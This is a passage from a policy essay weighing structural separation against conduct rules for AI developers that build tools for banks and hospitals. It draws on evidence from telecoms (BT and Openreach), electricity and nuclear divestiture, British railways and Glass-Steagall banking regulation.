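The BBVA case involves a frontier developer, but the evidence is much thinner. The reported rise in accuracy from under 60% to 80% comes from Fran Martínez López, the bank's head of risk transformation, in the Wall Street Journal report that Zhao relays. When BBVA announced its investment in the Deployment Company, it praised its collaboration with OpenAI but gave no accuracy figure.

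If accuracy means the share of answers that were correct, the tool's error rate at least halved, though one answer in five was still wrong. There was no comparison group, and the bank's own team might have reached 80% with a few more months or help from an ordinary consultancy. Having some AI agents check the work of others doesn't obviously require inside knowledge of OpenAI's models.

BBVA is an investor in the Deployment Company. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026), investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. BBVA's return therefore probably depends less on the company's success than an ordinary shareholder's would. Still, BBVA calls itself a flagship client of OpenAI, so it has other reasons to present the work favourably.

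Even if the improvement is real, it came from cooperation between two separate companies. The engineer was part of OpenAI's existing customer programme, and OpenAI did not own the bank. Separate companies can work closely together under a contract. BBVA says the partnership the two companies signed at the end of 2025 gives the bank preferential access to OpenAI's experts and most advanced models, and that they will work together on risk-analysis systems.

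A law that barred OpenAI only from owning or running a bank's credit-risk tool would have allowed all of this. If the law had also barred developers from building tools for high-stakes customers, the engineer could not have helped, and BBVA would have had to make up the missing 20 percentage points some other way.

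## The case for rules on conduct without separation

A government could let developers build and run tools for banks and hospitals, but regulate how they behave instead of what they own. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan drafted sample legislation for one such rule, a neutrality rule that would require a developer to treat similar customers alike, including its own applications. The rule is a competition measure, so it would cover only part of what a hospital needs.

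### The neutrality rule

The draft would cover any company that uses interstate or foreign communications to offer a foundation model, and any company that owns or controls one. It has no minimum size, and its definition of a foundation model includes AI components that use "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. Read literally, that definition includes a small firm's spam filter. A legislature that wanted to cover only frontier developers would have to narrow the draft.

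The main clause bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers", in wording modelled on the Communications Act of 1934. The ban covers price, including discounts and free trials, and quality, including speed, reliability, query limits and which versions of a model a customer can use. A developer that charged its own triage division half what it charged an independent toolmaker for the same service would probably break the rule. It could still charge more for a faster service, as long as both could buy it. Volume discounts are harder to judge, because the developer's division might be the only customer large enough to qualify. The draft doesn't define "similarly situated", so a regulator or court would have to decide whether a small toolmaker was comparable to the division.

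The rule applies to customers that the developer owns, has invested in or has a partnership with. It would cover the OpenAI Deployment Company and Ode with Anthropic, whoever controls them. It might also affect BBVA, which has preferential access to OpenAI's most advanced models. If a similar bank asked for the same access, OpenAI would have to justify treating it differently. But a triage team inside the developer might not count as a customer, since it buys nothing. Ramzanali and Rajan intend the rule to cover a developer's own uses, and separate accounts would help by recording a price for the team to pay.

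The rules would ban a developer outright from bundling its model with unrelated products, favouring its affiliates when computing power is scarce, or charging customers for switching models or using several at once. They would also ban it from using confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that application. The developer would have to publish its prices, its policies on service quality and its grounds for refusing customers.

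A developer could still lawfully refuse service to companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on government security lists. It could also refuse service to comply with laws and court orders, or to protect itself against fraud, other illegal activity and security incidents. It could not refuse a company for competing with it, so Anthropic could not have cut off the coding startup Windsurf when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it.

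The rule also has no exception for customers who are merely careless. If a contractor planned to run triage without a nurse checking the results, a developer that refused to supply it would have to argue that the refusal was reasonable. A version of the rule for hospitals should probably include a safety exception, although developers could then use safety as an excuse to refuse a rival.

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rules. Congress could choose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or another agency, and could also allow lawsuits by state attorneys general and private companies. They prefer a new law because an FTC regulation would face a court challenge, antitrust suits would have to proceed against one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to adopt neutrality voluntarily.

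### Two commentaries from Brookings

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (March 2026) argues that banning developers from the application market "makes no sense" because they bring "unique skills and resources" that can benefit customers, especially in coding. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Code, which gave programmers an attractive alternative to Cursor, a coding tool built largely on Anthropic's models. The commentary recommends the neutrality rule instead.

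Coding is a favourable example because a programmer can often test the output immediately and switch tools if it is poor, but a hospital may not discover a bad ranking until a patient has been harmed. Brookings also expected most law and finance firms to want an outside vendor to monitor and validate software used for consequential work, which is close to the second-check argument for separation. Google gives Brookings unrestricted donations, though Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings.

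The commentary does warn about developers competing with their customers. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service" without its approval. The Google and OpenAI terms that Brookings quotes are narrower and ban only developing competing models. A customer that lost access could move to another developer or to a Chinese open-weight model, so cutting off a rival might not work today. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, and all three might exclude the same rival. Existing US antitrust law would offer little help, because even a monopolist can often lawfully refuse to deal with a competitor.

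In May, Ramzanali and former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler reached much the same conclusion in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They write that building applications "is not the problem" and object instead to developers using their control of a model to slow down, cut off or copy the companies that depend on it. Ramzanali co-wrote the neutrality proposal, so this is not an independent endorsement of it.

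Neither commentary considers who should run a model in a hospital or a power grid. The political prospects for conduct rules are also uncertain. Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to act, but Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a bill on competition in online platforms in June. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports that industry opposed the bill again. The European Union already bans some self-preferencing by large platforms under its Digital Markets Act, but according to Ramzanali and Wheeler, the Commission recently decided not to extend the Act to generative AI.

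### What a hospital would need

Equal treatment doesn't protect patients if every toolmaker receives the same faulty model. Conduct rules for critical settings would also have to cover safety decisions, and a regulator would need some way to tell when a developer had broken the rules.

One such rule would require someone independent of the developer to approve each version of the triage tool before it reached patients. The regulator could detect breaches by comparing the approval dates with a log of which version ran on the ward. Changes to the tool's written instructions would have to count as new versions, because they can alter its rankings even when the model stays the same. Careless approvals would be harder to detect, but the regulator could repeat a sample of the tests and check whether the approver had ever refused or delayed a version.

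The developer's sales team should not be able to overrule the people who judge the tool's safety. The regulator could check whether the head of safety reports to the head of sales, or earns a bonus if the tool launches on time. Comparing drafts of a safety report might show that a warning disappeared after the sales team read it. But a phone call pressing the safety team to approve a launch leaves no such record, and the regulator would probably hear about it only from an interview or a whistleblower.

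Hospitals also need a practical right to switch developers, since a customer that can't leave has little power to object to a bad update. A regulator can easily find exit fees in contracts and invoices, but technical obstacles are less visible. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API, which would make it cheaper to move an application from one developer's model to another's. A regulator could also hold a drill in which a hospital runs last month's cases through a second model and records how long the change takes. If one developer's customers needed two weeks and another's needed six months, the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

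Outside auditors would need access to the model, the developer's test results and the hospital's record of corrected rankings. They should choose which cases to examine, and report any refusal or delay in giving them access directly to the regulator. Selective disclosure would be the hardest breach to find, because the auditors might not know that an unfavourable test existed. The regulator would have to compare the auditors' files with the developer's internal records.

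Congress has begun to consider audits. The draft Great American AI Act would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that draft federal legislation circulating in June left most deployers outside its direct scope, so an audit could cover the model alone and miss a fault in its link to patient records. Outside auditors also don't replace government staff. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that such a bill is "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

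### The problem of hidden conduct

Khan doubts that regulators can see enough to enforce rules like these. When the FCC separated telephone companies from data processing, it said that "subtle forms of favoritism" were numerous and hard to detect, and that even the injured company might not know about them. Khan also cites two mergers that the US government allowed on the condition that the companies follow conduct rules. Comcast broke the conditions of its merger with NBC. The Justice Department later investigated whether Live Nation, which had merged with Ticketmaster, was pressuring concert venues to use its ticketing service.

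Some favouritism in AI would be easy to measure. If a developer answered its own division's queries faster than a rival's, a regulator could send identical queries through both accounts and compare the times. But no test of the API would reveal that an engineer in the triage division had learned informally what the next model will do well and started designing for it three months before anyone else. OpenAI advertises its Deployment Company's close connection to its research teams, so this kind of advantage is part of the business model. Because of such difficulties, Narechania and Sitaraman say that neutrality rules may be only a "second-best" answer to self-preferencing.

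Defenders of conduct rules can reply that ownership bans also need policing, as they did with the coal railroads, and that a separated developer could still favour one toolmaker over another. Separation would remove its strongest motive to do so, but would also stop some useful cooperation. Khan accepts that bans prohibit harmless activity along with abuse, and considers some error acceptable for the sake of a clear rule. In a hospital, one such error might be keeping out the engineers who best understand the model.

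The objection is strongest against neutrality rules and internal barriers, which are meant to control favouritism and pressure inside one company. It is much weaker against independent approval and outside audits, which a separated industry would also need, since an independent operator can install an untested update as easily as a developer can.

Conduct rules and separation can also work together. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), the economist Hal Singer proposed a tribunal that would hear complaints of discrimination one by one. It could order a platform to stop discriminating, make it pay its victims' lost profits, and break up repeat offenders. Singer acknowledged that monitoring costs money and that platforms with better information could game the rules. The threat of a break-up gives a company more reason to comply, but the tribunal still has to detect violations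 before it can punish them.

### BT and Openreach

Britain has spent two decades trying to make one integrated company, BT, treat its rivals fairly. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, owns a network of lines, ducts and poles used by both its own retail business and competitors such as TalkTalk. In 2005 it avoided referral to the competition authority by giving undertakings to Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, under which it set up Openreach as a functionally separate division to run the network. Ofcom's *Notice of release of undertakings given by British Telecommunications plc* records that by February 2016 the regulator had concluded that BT could still discriminate against its rivals.

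The main problem was that BT's group management still made the big decisions about investment in new networks, and could choose what suited BT's own retail business. Rivals could therefore lose out even if Openreach handled every order fairly.

BT offered reforms in July 2016, but Ofcom thought them too weak. Openreach would have remained a division of BT, with BT's chief executive and finance chief closely involved in managing it. Both could also have seen confidential information from rivals while Openreach was consulting those rivals. Ofcom explains in *Delivering a more independent Openreach* (2017) that it feared direct but "hard to identify" influence from BT, which is essentially Khan's objection.

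After Ofcom moved to impose legal separation, BT agreed to it in March 2017. Openreach became a company with its own staff, a mostly independent board and a legal purpose of serving all customers equally. BT still owns Openreach and the network, and sets the limits of Openreach's budget. According to Ofcom's *BT agrees to legal separation of Openreach*, the regulator chose this arrangement, which is close to a ring-fence, over a sale to avoid delay and disruption. It kept full structural separation as an option. TalkTalk's *Legal separation of Openreach* (2017) argued that BT had "gamed" the old rules and that a full split was still necessary, though as a rival TalkTalk had an interest in weakening BT.

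The new arrangement gave Ofcom much more to inspect. Openreach's chief executive must report every month on discussions with BT's chief executive. BT must tell Ofcom if it plans to veto Openreach's choice of chief executive, or if it rejects an investment because the investment could harm the wider group. It must list any of its employees who have received rivals' confidential information. A dedicated unit at Ofcom reads minutes and summaries of meetings, and can interview staff or work on site when it has a particular concern. A health regulator could demand similar records from a developer, such as a monthly account of what its heads of sales and safety discussed.

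The results since then look fairly good. In September 2025 the unit reported that the arrangement was working well, with few breaches and no new formal investigations, according to Ofcom's regularly updated *Monitoring of compliance with the new governance arrangements relating to Openreach* (2017). But BT's and Openreach's own monitoring offices counted the breaches, so the low number could reflect good behaviour or poor detection. More than two-thirds of British homes can now get full-fibre broadband, according to BT (2025). But rival networks were also building, and Ofcom had introduced other rules to encourage investment, so legal separation may explain only part of this coverage.

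Ofcom took more than ten years to conclude that the first version of Openreach wasn't independent enough, even though it was overseeing one company whose network of ducts and poles changed slowly. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, two months before Ofcom reached that conclusion.

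## What separation did in electricity and railways

Governments split up electricity companies and railways because one company owned a network that its competitors had to use, which was also why Ofcom intervened at BT. An electric utility typically owned power stations, the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power between regions, and the distribution lines that take it to homes. A second set of lines would have cost too much, so an independent power station had to use a rival's lines to reach customers, and the rival could overcharge it or claim that the lines were full. In the comparison with AI, the model corresponds to the grid or the track, and the tools that depend on the model correspond to the power stations or trains.

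### Who controls the grid

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) began with a mild remedy, Order 888 of 1996, which required functional separation between generation and transmission. Each utility also had to set a separate price for transmission and charge it to its own electricity traders too. *Divestiture Policy and Operating Efficiency in U.S. Electric Power Distribution* (Kwoka, Ozturk and Pollitt, 2008) states that the order did not stop utilities from exploiting their control of the grid.

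In 1999, FERC's Order 2000 encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to independent organisations. The utility still owns the wires and earns a regulated return on them, but the independent operator decides who can use a crowded line. Some regions never adopted the arrangement. An AI version would leave ownership with the developer and let an independent body decide which customers get a new model first, or who gets computing power when it is scarce.

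Many states went further and pushed utilities to give up their power plants. Between 1992 and 2000, utilities sold about 300 plants or moved them to affiliates outside the regulated business. Those plants made up 22% of the country's generating capacity. New Hampshire and Connecticut ordered utilities to divest, while other states offered something in return, such as approval of a merger.

The European Union also started with mild rules and tightened them. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) traces the change from basic access rules in 1996 to a 2003 directive that required legal unbundling, meaning the grid had to be a separate company but could keep the same owner. Two companies with the same owner can still act as one, for instance if the grid company favours its sister company's power stations. The EU's 2009 energy package gave member states three stricter options for transmission.

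Ownership unbundling bars a company that produces or sells electricity from controlling the grid. A second option lets the power company keep the grid while an independent system operator runs it and plans its investments. A third lets the power company both own and run the grid through a subsidiary called an independent transmission operator. France and Germany pressed for the third option because they did not want to force their power companies to sell their grids.

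The independent transmission operator has to follow detailed rules in exchange. It must have its own staff, computer systems and brand, and most of its senior managers can't have worked for the rest of the group in the previous three years. The group may not lend it employees, whereas OpenAI lends employees to its Deployment Company.

### What divestiture did to costs

Splitting a utility can raise or lower its costs. An integrated company can schedule power station repairs for a week when the grid can spare the station, without first negotiating a contract. But managers who run only one business may run it better.

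Kwoka and colleagues tested the effect on 73 American distribution businesses between 1994 and 2003. Of these, 28 belonged to utilities that gave up at least half of their generating plant. They scored each business's efficiency from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the most efficient businesses doing similar work. A score of 0.7 meant the best could have done the same job for 70% of the cost.

Efficiency hardly changed where utilities had divested voluntarily or as part of a deal, but it fell in the eight cases where a state had forced them to divest. In the final version of the study, published in 2010, Kwoka, Pollitt and Sergici put the loss from forced divestiture at 0.055 points, according to *The Direct Costs and Benefits of US Electric Utility Divestitures* (Triebs and Pollitt, 2015). That is about 8% of the average score in the 2008 version. Estimates in that version ranged from 0.029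 to 0.148 points, depending on the comparison, so the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

A separation law would force AI developers to sell, so the difference between forced and voluntary sales matters here. Companies that sell voluntarily have probably worked out that they can manage without the business they are selling. But part of the measured loss may be an accounting effect. Triebs and Pollitt point out that utilities sometimes moved costs from generation, which now faced competition, to distribution, where customers had no choice but to pay. That would have made distribution look less efficient than it was.

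To avoid this problem, Triebs and Pollitt examined generation, transmission and distribution together, for 138 utilities between 1994 and 2006. They estimated that competition and separation combined produced anything from a loss of $16 million to a gain of $24 billion, depending on what they assumed about the underlying technology. Even the loss was less than 0.01% of the divested businesses' costs. Divestiture often hurt efficiency at first, but companies adjusted over time. The range is too wide to show how much separation saved, but it suggests a large permanent loss is unlikely.

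### Ownership or competition?

States often opened their electricity markets to competition around the time utilities sold their power stations, so an improvement after a sale could have come from either change.

*Do Markets Reduce Costs?* (Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, 2007) provides the best evidence that competition can cut costs without a change of owner. In states that opened their markets, investor-owned plants cut their labour and other non-fuel costs by 3% to 5% for the same output, compared with investor-owned plants elsewhere. The saving was 6% to 12% compared with plants owned by governments and cooperatives, which the reforms barely affected. The sample excluded plants after their sale, so these savings apparently came from the prospect of competition and can't be explained by new owners.

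A 2005 study by James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found that fossil-fuel plants became about 2% more fuel-efficient after utilities divested them. But plants that stayed with their utilities improved by about as much when regulators rewarded efficiency.

Triebs and Pollitt reached a different conclusion by comparing utilities that had divested with others in the same restructured states, where both groups faced competition. Under most of their assumptions, separation itself helped, and its effect was much larger than that of competition. Because their results vary so much with those assumptions, they are weaker evidence than the cost savings at plants that never changed hands.

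Under traditional regulation, a utility's prices covered its costs, so it gained little if its nuclear reactor ran for more days in the year. An independent owner could sell the extra electricity at the market price and keep the profit. From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of America's 103 reactors to independent power producers. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that deregulation and the consolidation that came with it were associated with a 10% rise in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. According to Benson, Davis and Wolfram valued the extra output at about $2.5 billion, with higher operating and investment costs offsetting about 14% of that.

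Benson then looked for the same effect in reactors around the world and found clear gains only in the United States and Canada. For privately owned reactors there, competition without separation made almost no difference, while separation raised availability by about seven percentage points whether or not the region had a formal wholesale market. This seems to favour separation over competition as the cause, although a separated owner could profit from running its reactors more even without a formal market.

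Bruce Power, for example, is a private partnership that leases eight reactors from their public owner in Ontario. It earns a contracted price for each megawatt-hour, so it has a strong incentive to keep the reactors running even though it doesn't own them. Benson's results are also preliminary. An alternative method suggested smaller effects, possibly zero, though Benson had little confidence that its code was correct.

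### Safety after the nuclear sales

Some policymakers feared that the new owners had achieved higher output by skipping safety work. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) tested this by comparing how safety changed at reactors that utilities sold and at reactors that they kept. National trends, such as better equipment, should have affected both groups, so the comparison removes their effect.

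The study covered fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure, and unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the reactors that changed hands, relative to the others. Hausman cautions that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the results were similar under several methods.

Hausman's explanation is that a malfunction can shut a reactor down for weeks, and an independent owner loses the profit from those weeks, while a utility whose customers cover its costs has less to lose. Better maintenance therefore pays for itself for the independent owner, and it improves both output and safety.

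Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, identified problems with the data and methods in this line of research. After making corrections, they found a much smaller effect on one of the measures, unplanned emergency shutdowns, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither study found that safety got worse. The sales probably did no noticeable harm to everyday safety and may have improved it a little.

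That is encouraging for separation, but Hausman gives important caveats. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so the study assumes that small failures are a guide to large ones. The result also depends on a strict regulator that can shut a reactor down. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs.

An independent company running a triage tool would not face the same financial pressure. If the tool ranks a heart attack too low, the company keeps earning its fee unless someone notices the mistake and can penalise the company.

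The nuclear sales also didn't separate developers from operators, because companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric already designed America's reactors while utilities ran them. The sales separated the reactors from the rest of the utility, including its wires. Hausman's study shows that a specialised, profit-seeking company can safely operate a dangerous machine that another company designed, at least under close supervision, but it can't show whether a designer such as Westinghouse would have operated the reactors better.

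### Railtrack and Hatfield

Britain divided its railway into more pieces. Until the mid-1990s the state-owned British Rail ran both track and trains. The government then gave the track, signals and stations to a new company, Railtrack, which it privatised in 1996. It awarded other private companies contracts to run passenger trains. It also sold British Rail's maintenance units, so Railtrack had to hire contractors to maintain its track.

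On 17 October 2000, an express train from London to Leeds was travelling at about 115 miles per hour near Hatfield when a cracked rail broke apart beneath it. Four people died. The cracks came from metal fatigue caused by the repeated pressure of wheels. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had known for months that the rail needed replacing. Replacement rails were available, but nobody had installed them or ordered trains to slow down.

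The independent board that investigated the derailment published its final report in 2006. It found that Balfour Beatty had failed to inspect and maintain the rail to Railtrack's standards. It also found that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work and to organise the replacement of worn rails effectively. Some of the Railtrack staff who were supposed to check track quality lacked the engineering knowledge to do so. Railtrack had the authority to order repairs or slow the trains, but much of the expertise had gone to the contractors.

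After the derailment, Railtrack didn't know how many other rails were in a similar condition. It imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted services for months. In October 2001 the government had the company placed in administration, a form of insolvency. Its successor, Network Rail, later took maintenance back in-house from contractors.

The Hatfield accident, sometimes cited as proof that separating track from trains was dangerous, resulted mainly from a failure between the company that owned the track and the company that maintained it. The train operator was not to blame. One accident is also weak evidence about overall safety. Andrew Evans's *Rail Safety and Rail Privatisation in Britain* (2007) examined the longer record and found no evidence that privatisation had made train accidents more frequent.

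The closest AI equivalent to Hatfield would be a hospital that hired a contractor to run its triage tool and kept no staff who could judge the contractor's work. If an update then made the tool worse, the developer might know about the fault, the contractor might see its effects, and the hospital might have the authority to stop the tool, but it could still stay in use. A separation law could make this more likely by adding another company to the chain, and an operator without its own experts would be a poor second check.

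### Busy networks and reunification

Separation also had different effects on different railways. *Does Vertical Separation Reduce Cost?* (Mizutani and Uranishi, 2013) compared the costs of 30 railway organisations in 23 countries from 1994 to 2007. Separating track from train operations tended to reduce costs where few trains used each stretch of track, but increased them where traffic was heavy. A plausible reason is that one late repair or slow train on a crowded line delays many other trains, so the companies have to coordinate constantly.

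Mizutani, Smith and colleagues (2015) later compared full separation and full integration with a holding company, in which track and trains are separate businesses under one owner. Their paper, *Comparing the Costs of Vertical Separation, Integration, and Intermediate Organisational Structures*, found that the best structure depends on the amount and type of traffic a network carries. Both studies measured costs, not safety.

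Britain has decided to put track and trains back together. The Railways Bill would create Great British Railways, a publicly owned body that would manage the track, run most passenger trains, and set timetables and fares. The Department for Transport's *Railways Bill* page lists ending fragmentation and improving accountability as the aims. The House of Lords received the Bill in June 2026, and it was still not law when UK Parliament's *Railways Bill* page was last updated on 17 November. Rail Technology Magazine reported in the summer that the new body would start work in 2027, about a year after the Bill becomes law. Further delay in Parliament could therefore push the start into 2028.

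Around half of the train companies were already under public control by then. Ministers said these were performing better than the private ones, though the government has an interest in saying so. The government is both nationalising the trains and reuniting them with the track, so if services improve, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

Reunification also brings back the problem separation was meant to solve. Freight companies and some private passenger services will still need the track, and Great British Railways will decide their access while running its own trains. The Bill therefore includes new rules on access, with the rail regulator hearing appeals. These are conduct rules, much like the ones Ramzanali and Rajan propose for AI developers.

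### Grids, tracks and models

A grid is easier to separate from its users than a model is. Electricity is the same whoever generates it, and a meter records how much each company delivers. If the grid operator turns away an independent power station because the line is full, a regulator can check whether it was. A triage company that suspects a developer of giving it a worse model has no comparable measurement, because the quality of a model's answers varies from task to task, and a general test may miss a weakness in judging how urgent a patient's chest pain is.

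The grid also changes slowly. A new transmission line can take ten years to plan and build, so companies can rely on the same access terms for a long time. An AI developer may replace its model every few months, and each time the operator has to test the new version, adjust its software and agree on how long the old one will stay available. In this respect AI is more like a busy railway than a quiet one, which suggests that separation would be relatively expensive. Rules that kept old versions running longer would reduce the cost but also delay improvements.

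Power stations improved when their operators could profit from better performance, sometimes without a change of owner, and this is probably the lesson from electricity that applies best to AI. A hospital could do something similar by cutting the fee of whoever runs its triage tool each time an independent review finds a serious mistake. It would have to pay for regular reviews of patient records, because a triage tool keeps running after it misjudges a patient and the mistake can go unnoticed.

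## What separation did in banking

Banking reformers worried that a company would misjudge its own product because it profited from the sale, whereas reformers in electricity and railways worried mainly about access to a network. The banking concern is close to the fear that a developer's triage division would approve a weak model.

### The conflict behind the Glass-Steagall Act

In the 1920s many American commercial banks, which take deposits and make loans, also sold shares and bonds to the public. Suppose such a bank had lent $5 million to a manufacturer and learned from the manufacturer's accounts that the company was in trouble. The bank could help the manufacturer issue bonds, assure investors that the bonds were sound, and have the manufacturer repay the loan with the proceeds. The bank would earn a fee and avoid the loss, and the investors would be left with the bad debt. Drucker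 and Puri's survey of the research, *Banks in Capital Markets* (2006), notes that a bank that did this often would damage its reputation, which might be enough to stop it.

After the 1929 crash, a Senate investigation led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora concluded that banks had abused this position. *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a report for Congress (Carpenter, Murphy and Murphy, 2016), describes the investigation's finding that some banks sent depositors who asked for impartial investment advice to the banks' own securities affiliates, which "unloaded securities owned by them" on these customers.

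The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 barred commercial banks from dealing in most securities or underwriting them (buying new issues to resell to investors). Government bonds were exempt. Securities firms could no longer take deposits, and the two kinds of firm could not share owners or directors. Firms had a year to choose between commercial and investment banking. J.P. Morgan remained a commercial bank, and some of its partners left to found an investment bank, Morgan Stanley. Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* reports that the split caused little controversy at the time. People argued much more about federal deposit insurance, which the same law created.

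The Act separated the companies but did not stop them from doing business together. A commercial bank could still make a loan and sell it to an unrelated firm, which could sell it on to investors. The Act also did not limit how large either kind of firm could grow.

### How the separation eroded

The Act banned commercial banks from affiliating with firms "engaged principally" in securities, and the Federal Reserve had to decide what "principally" meant. In 1987 it let banking groups own securities subsidiaries, as long as no more than 5% of a subsidiary's revenue came from business the bank itself was forbidden to do. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. A subsidiary could stay under the limit by also trading large amounts of government bonds, which the law had always allowed. The Federal Reserve had approved at least 41 of these subsidiaries by the time Congress changed the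 law.

Banks wanted the change because they were losing customers. In the 1970s inflation pushed market interest rates well above the legal cap on what banks could pay depositors, so savers moved their money into funds run by securities firms. Large companies found they could borrow more cheaply from investors than from banks. The Supreme Court warned in 1971 of the "subtle hazards" of mixing banking and securities, such as a bank feeling pressure to rescue its own failing investment fund. But in the same ruling it told courts to respect a regulator's reasonable reading of the Act. Regulators began to explain their decisions at length, and courts approved most of them.

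In 1999 the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act repealed the bans on common ownership and shared directors. It kept the other two restrictions, so a deposit-taking bank still can't underwrite most securities itself and a securities firm still can't take deposits. One group can own both, but it has to keep them in separate subsidiaries and follow limits on dealings between them. The so-called repeal of Glass-Steagall was therefore closer to a move from structural separation to a ring-fence.

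### Were the banks' bonds worse?

If banks had routinely sold their own bad loans to the public, the bonds they underwrote should have defaulted more often than those from independent investment banks. Kroszner and Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, tested this with industrial bonds issued between 1921 and 1929. They matched 121 bonds underwritten by commercial banks' affiliates with 121 from investment banks. The bonds in each pair had the same credit rating, were similar in size and maturity, and came out within six months of each other.

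| Matched bonds in default by 1940 | Commercial banks | Investment banks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bonds | 23% | 32% |
| Share of dollar value | 11% | 28% |

The commercial banks' bonds did better, mainly among those with low credit ratings, where a dishonest bank would have had the most to hide. Kroszner and Rajan think investors knew about the conflict of interest and were suspicious, so banks could sell only good bonds. Another study by Puri, also from 1994, found that the two banks at the centre of the Senate hearings had much higher default rates than other banks, so Congress may have based a rule for the whole industry on its worst members.

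This is some of the best evidence against separation, because it tests the conflict of interest directly. But a bond default is public, and investors who lose money remember who sold them the bond, whereas a triage tool's mistakes can go unnoticed.

### Departments and affiliates

Before 1933, a bank could underwrite bonds through an in-house department or through an affiliate with its own capital and board of directors. In *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1995, published as a journal article in 1997), Kroszner and Rajan tested whether investors trusted departments or affiliates more by comparing the initial yields on 422 industrial bonds from 1925 to 1929. The yield is the annual return that investors demand, so a lower yield means they will pay more for the bond.

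Bonds underwritten by a bank's affiliates yielded 0.12 to 0.23 percentage points less than bonds underwritten by its internal departments, after allowing for other differences. On a $10 million issue, that would save the borrower $12,000 to $23,000 a year. The departments appeared to underwrite bonds from stronger companies, yet got lower prices. Investors apparently feared that a department would help the loan officers it worked alongside get rid of bad loans. An affiliate had its own capital and directors, which made its judgement more credible even though the bank still owned it. Banks moved towards affiliates during the 1920s, and regulation doesn't seem to explain the change.

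The study suggests that a developer might earn hospitals' trust without selling its triage business, by putting it in a separate company with an independent board. So far, however, the AI market seems to reward integration, since OpenAI advertises its Deployment Company's closeness to its researchers.

The finding is also disputed. In 1996 Puri found that in-house departments got better prices than investment banks did, while affiliates did not. Drucker and Puri point to differences in the samples and methods and say more research is needed.

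Evidence from the 1990s is less favourable to the banks. In *Are universal banks better underwriters?*, Focarelli, Marques-Ibanez and Pozzolo (2011) studied about 4,000 corporate debt securities issued while the Federal Reserve was loosening the rules. Securities underwritten by banks' subsidiaries were more likely to default than those underwritten by investment banks, especially among riskier issues and in the subsidiaries' first years in the market. For much of the decade, these subsidiaries had their own capital and faced limits on sharing information, money and staff with the bank. But Carpenter and colleagues report that the study found no sign of the self-dealing that Pecora had described. The banks may have lowered their standards to win business, or lacked experience.

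AI developers could make either mistake, since they are new to hospitals and competing for customers. A separation law would keep them out, but an independent contractor entering the same market might be just as inexperienced and eager to grow.

### The 1999 repeal and the 2008 crisis

The United States had its worst financial crisis since the Depression less than ten years after the repeal. Thomas Hoenig, then vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, argued in 2013 that the repeal had let the aggressive culture of securities trading replace the caution of commercial banking. Wilmarth (2024), an emeritus law professor at George Washington University, wants a new Glass-Steagall Act to break up universal banks, which combine the two businesses. In a book reviewed by the Richmond Fed, he credits the old separation with a long period of financial stability.

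The main objection is that the old law would have allowed most of what went wrong. Many of the losses came from home loans, which had always been part of commercial banking. Lenders that weren't banks could make reckless mortgages and sell them to investment banks, which could package them as securities, all without a commercial bank owning a securities firm. One money market fund's losses on debt issued by a securities firm set off a run on other funds. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, later argued that the old law would have made the crisis harder to contain, because it would have blocked the commercial bank JPMorgan from buying the failing investment bank Bear Stearns.

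The decades of stability after 1933 also don't settle whether separation made banking safer. Deposit insurance began at almost the same time and gave depositors a more direct reason not to panic. Canada never separated commercial and investment banking as strictly, and its banking system was more stable than America's in both the 1930s and 2008.

The repeal probably didn't cause the crisis, though it may have made it somewhat worse. If the securities that Focarelli and colleagues studied are a guide, banks that were new to underwriting may have added to the supply of bad debt. But separation couldn't stop two unrelated firms from passing along a bad loan when each made money from the sale and neither kept the risk. A developer and an independent operator could pass along a badly tested model in much the same way.

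### The Volcker rule

After the crisis, Congress chose a narrower ban. The Volcker rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, stops banks from trading securities with their own money to make a profit and restricts their investments in hedge funds. Banks can still trade on behalf of customers. The rule applies to every company in a banking group, including securities subsidiaries, which makes it stricter than Glass-Steagall in this respect.

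In practice, trading for customers is hard to distinguish from the speculation that the rule forbids. When a customer wants to sell a bond quickly, a bank may buy it and hold it until another buyer appears. If the price rises in the meantime, the bank makes money, as a speculator would.

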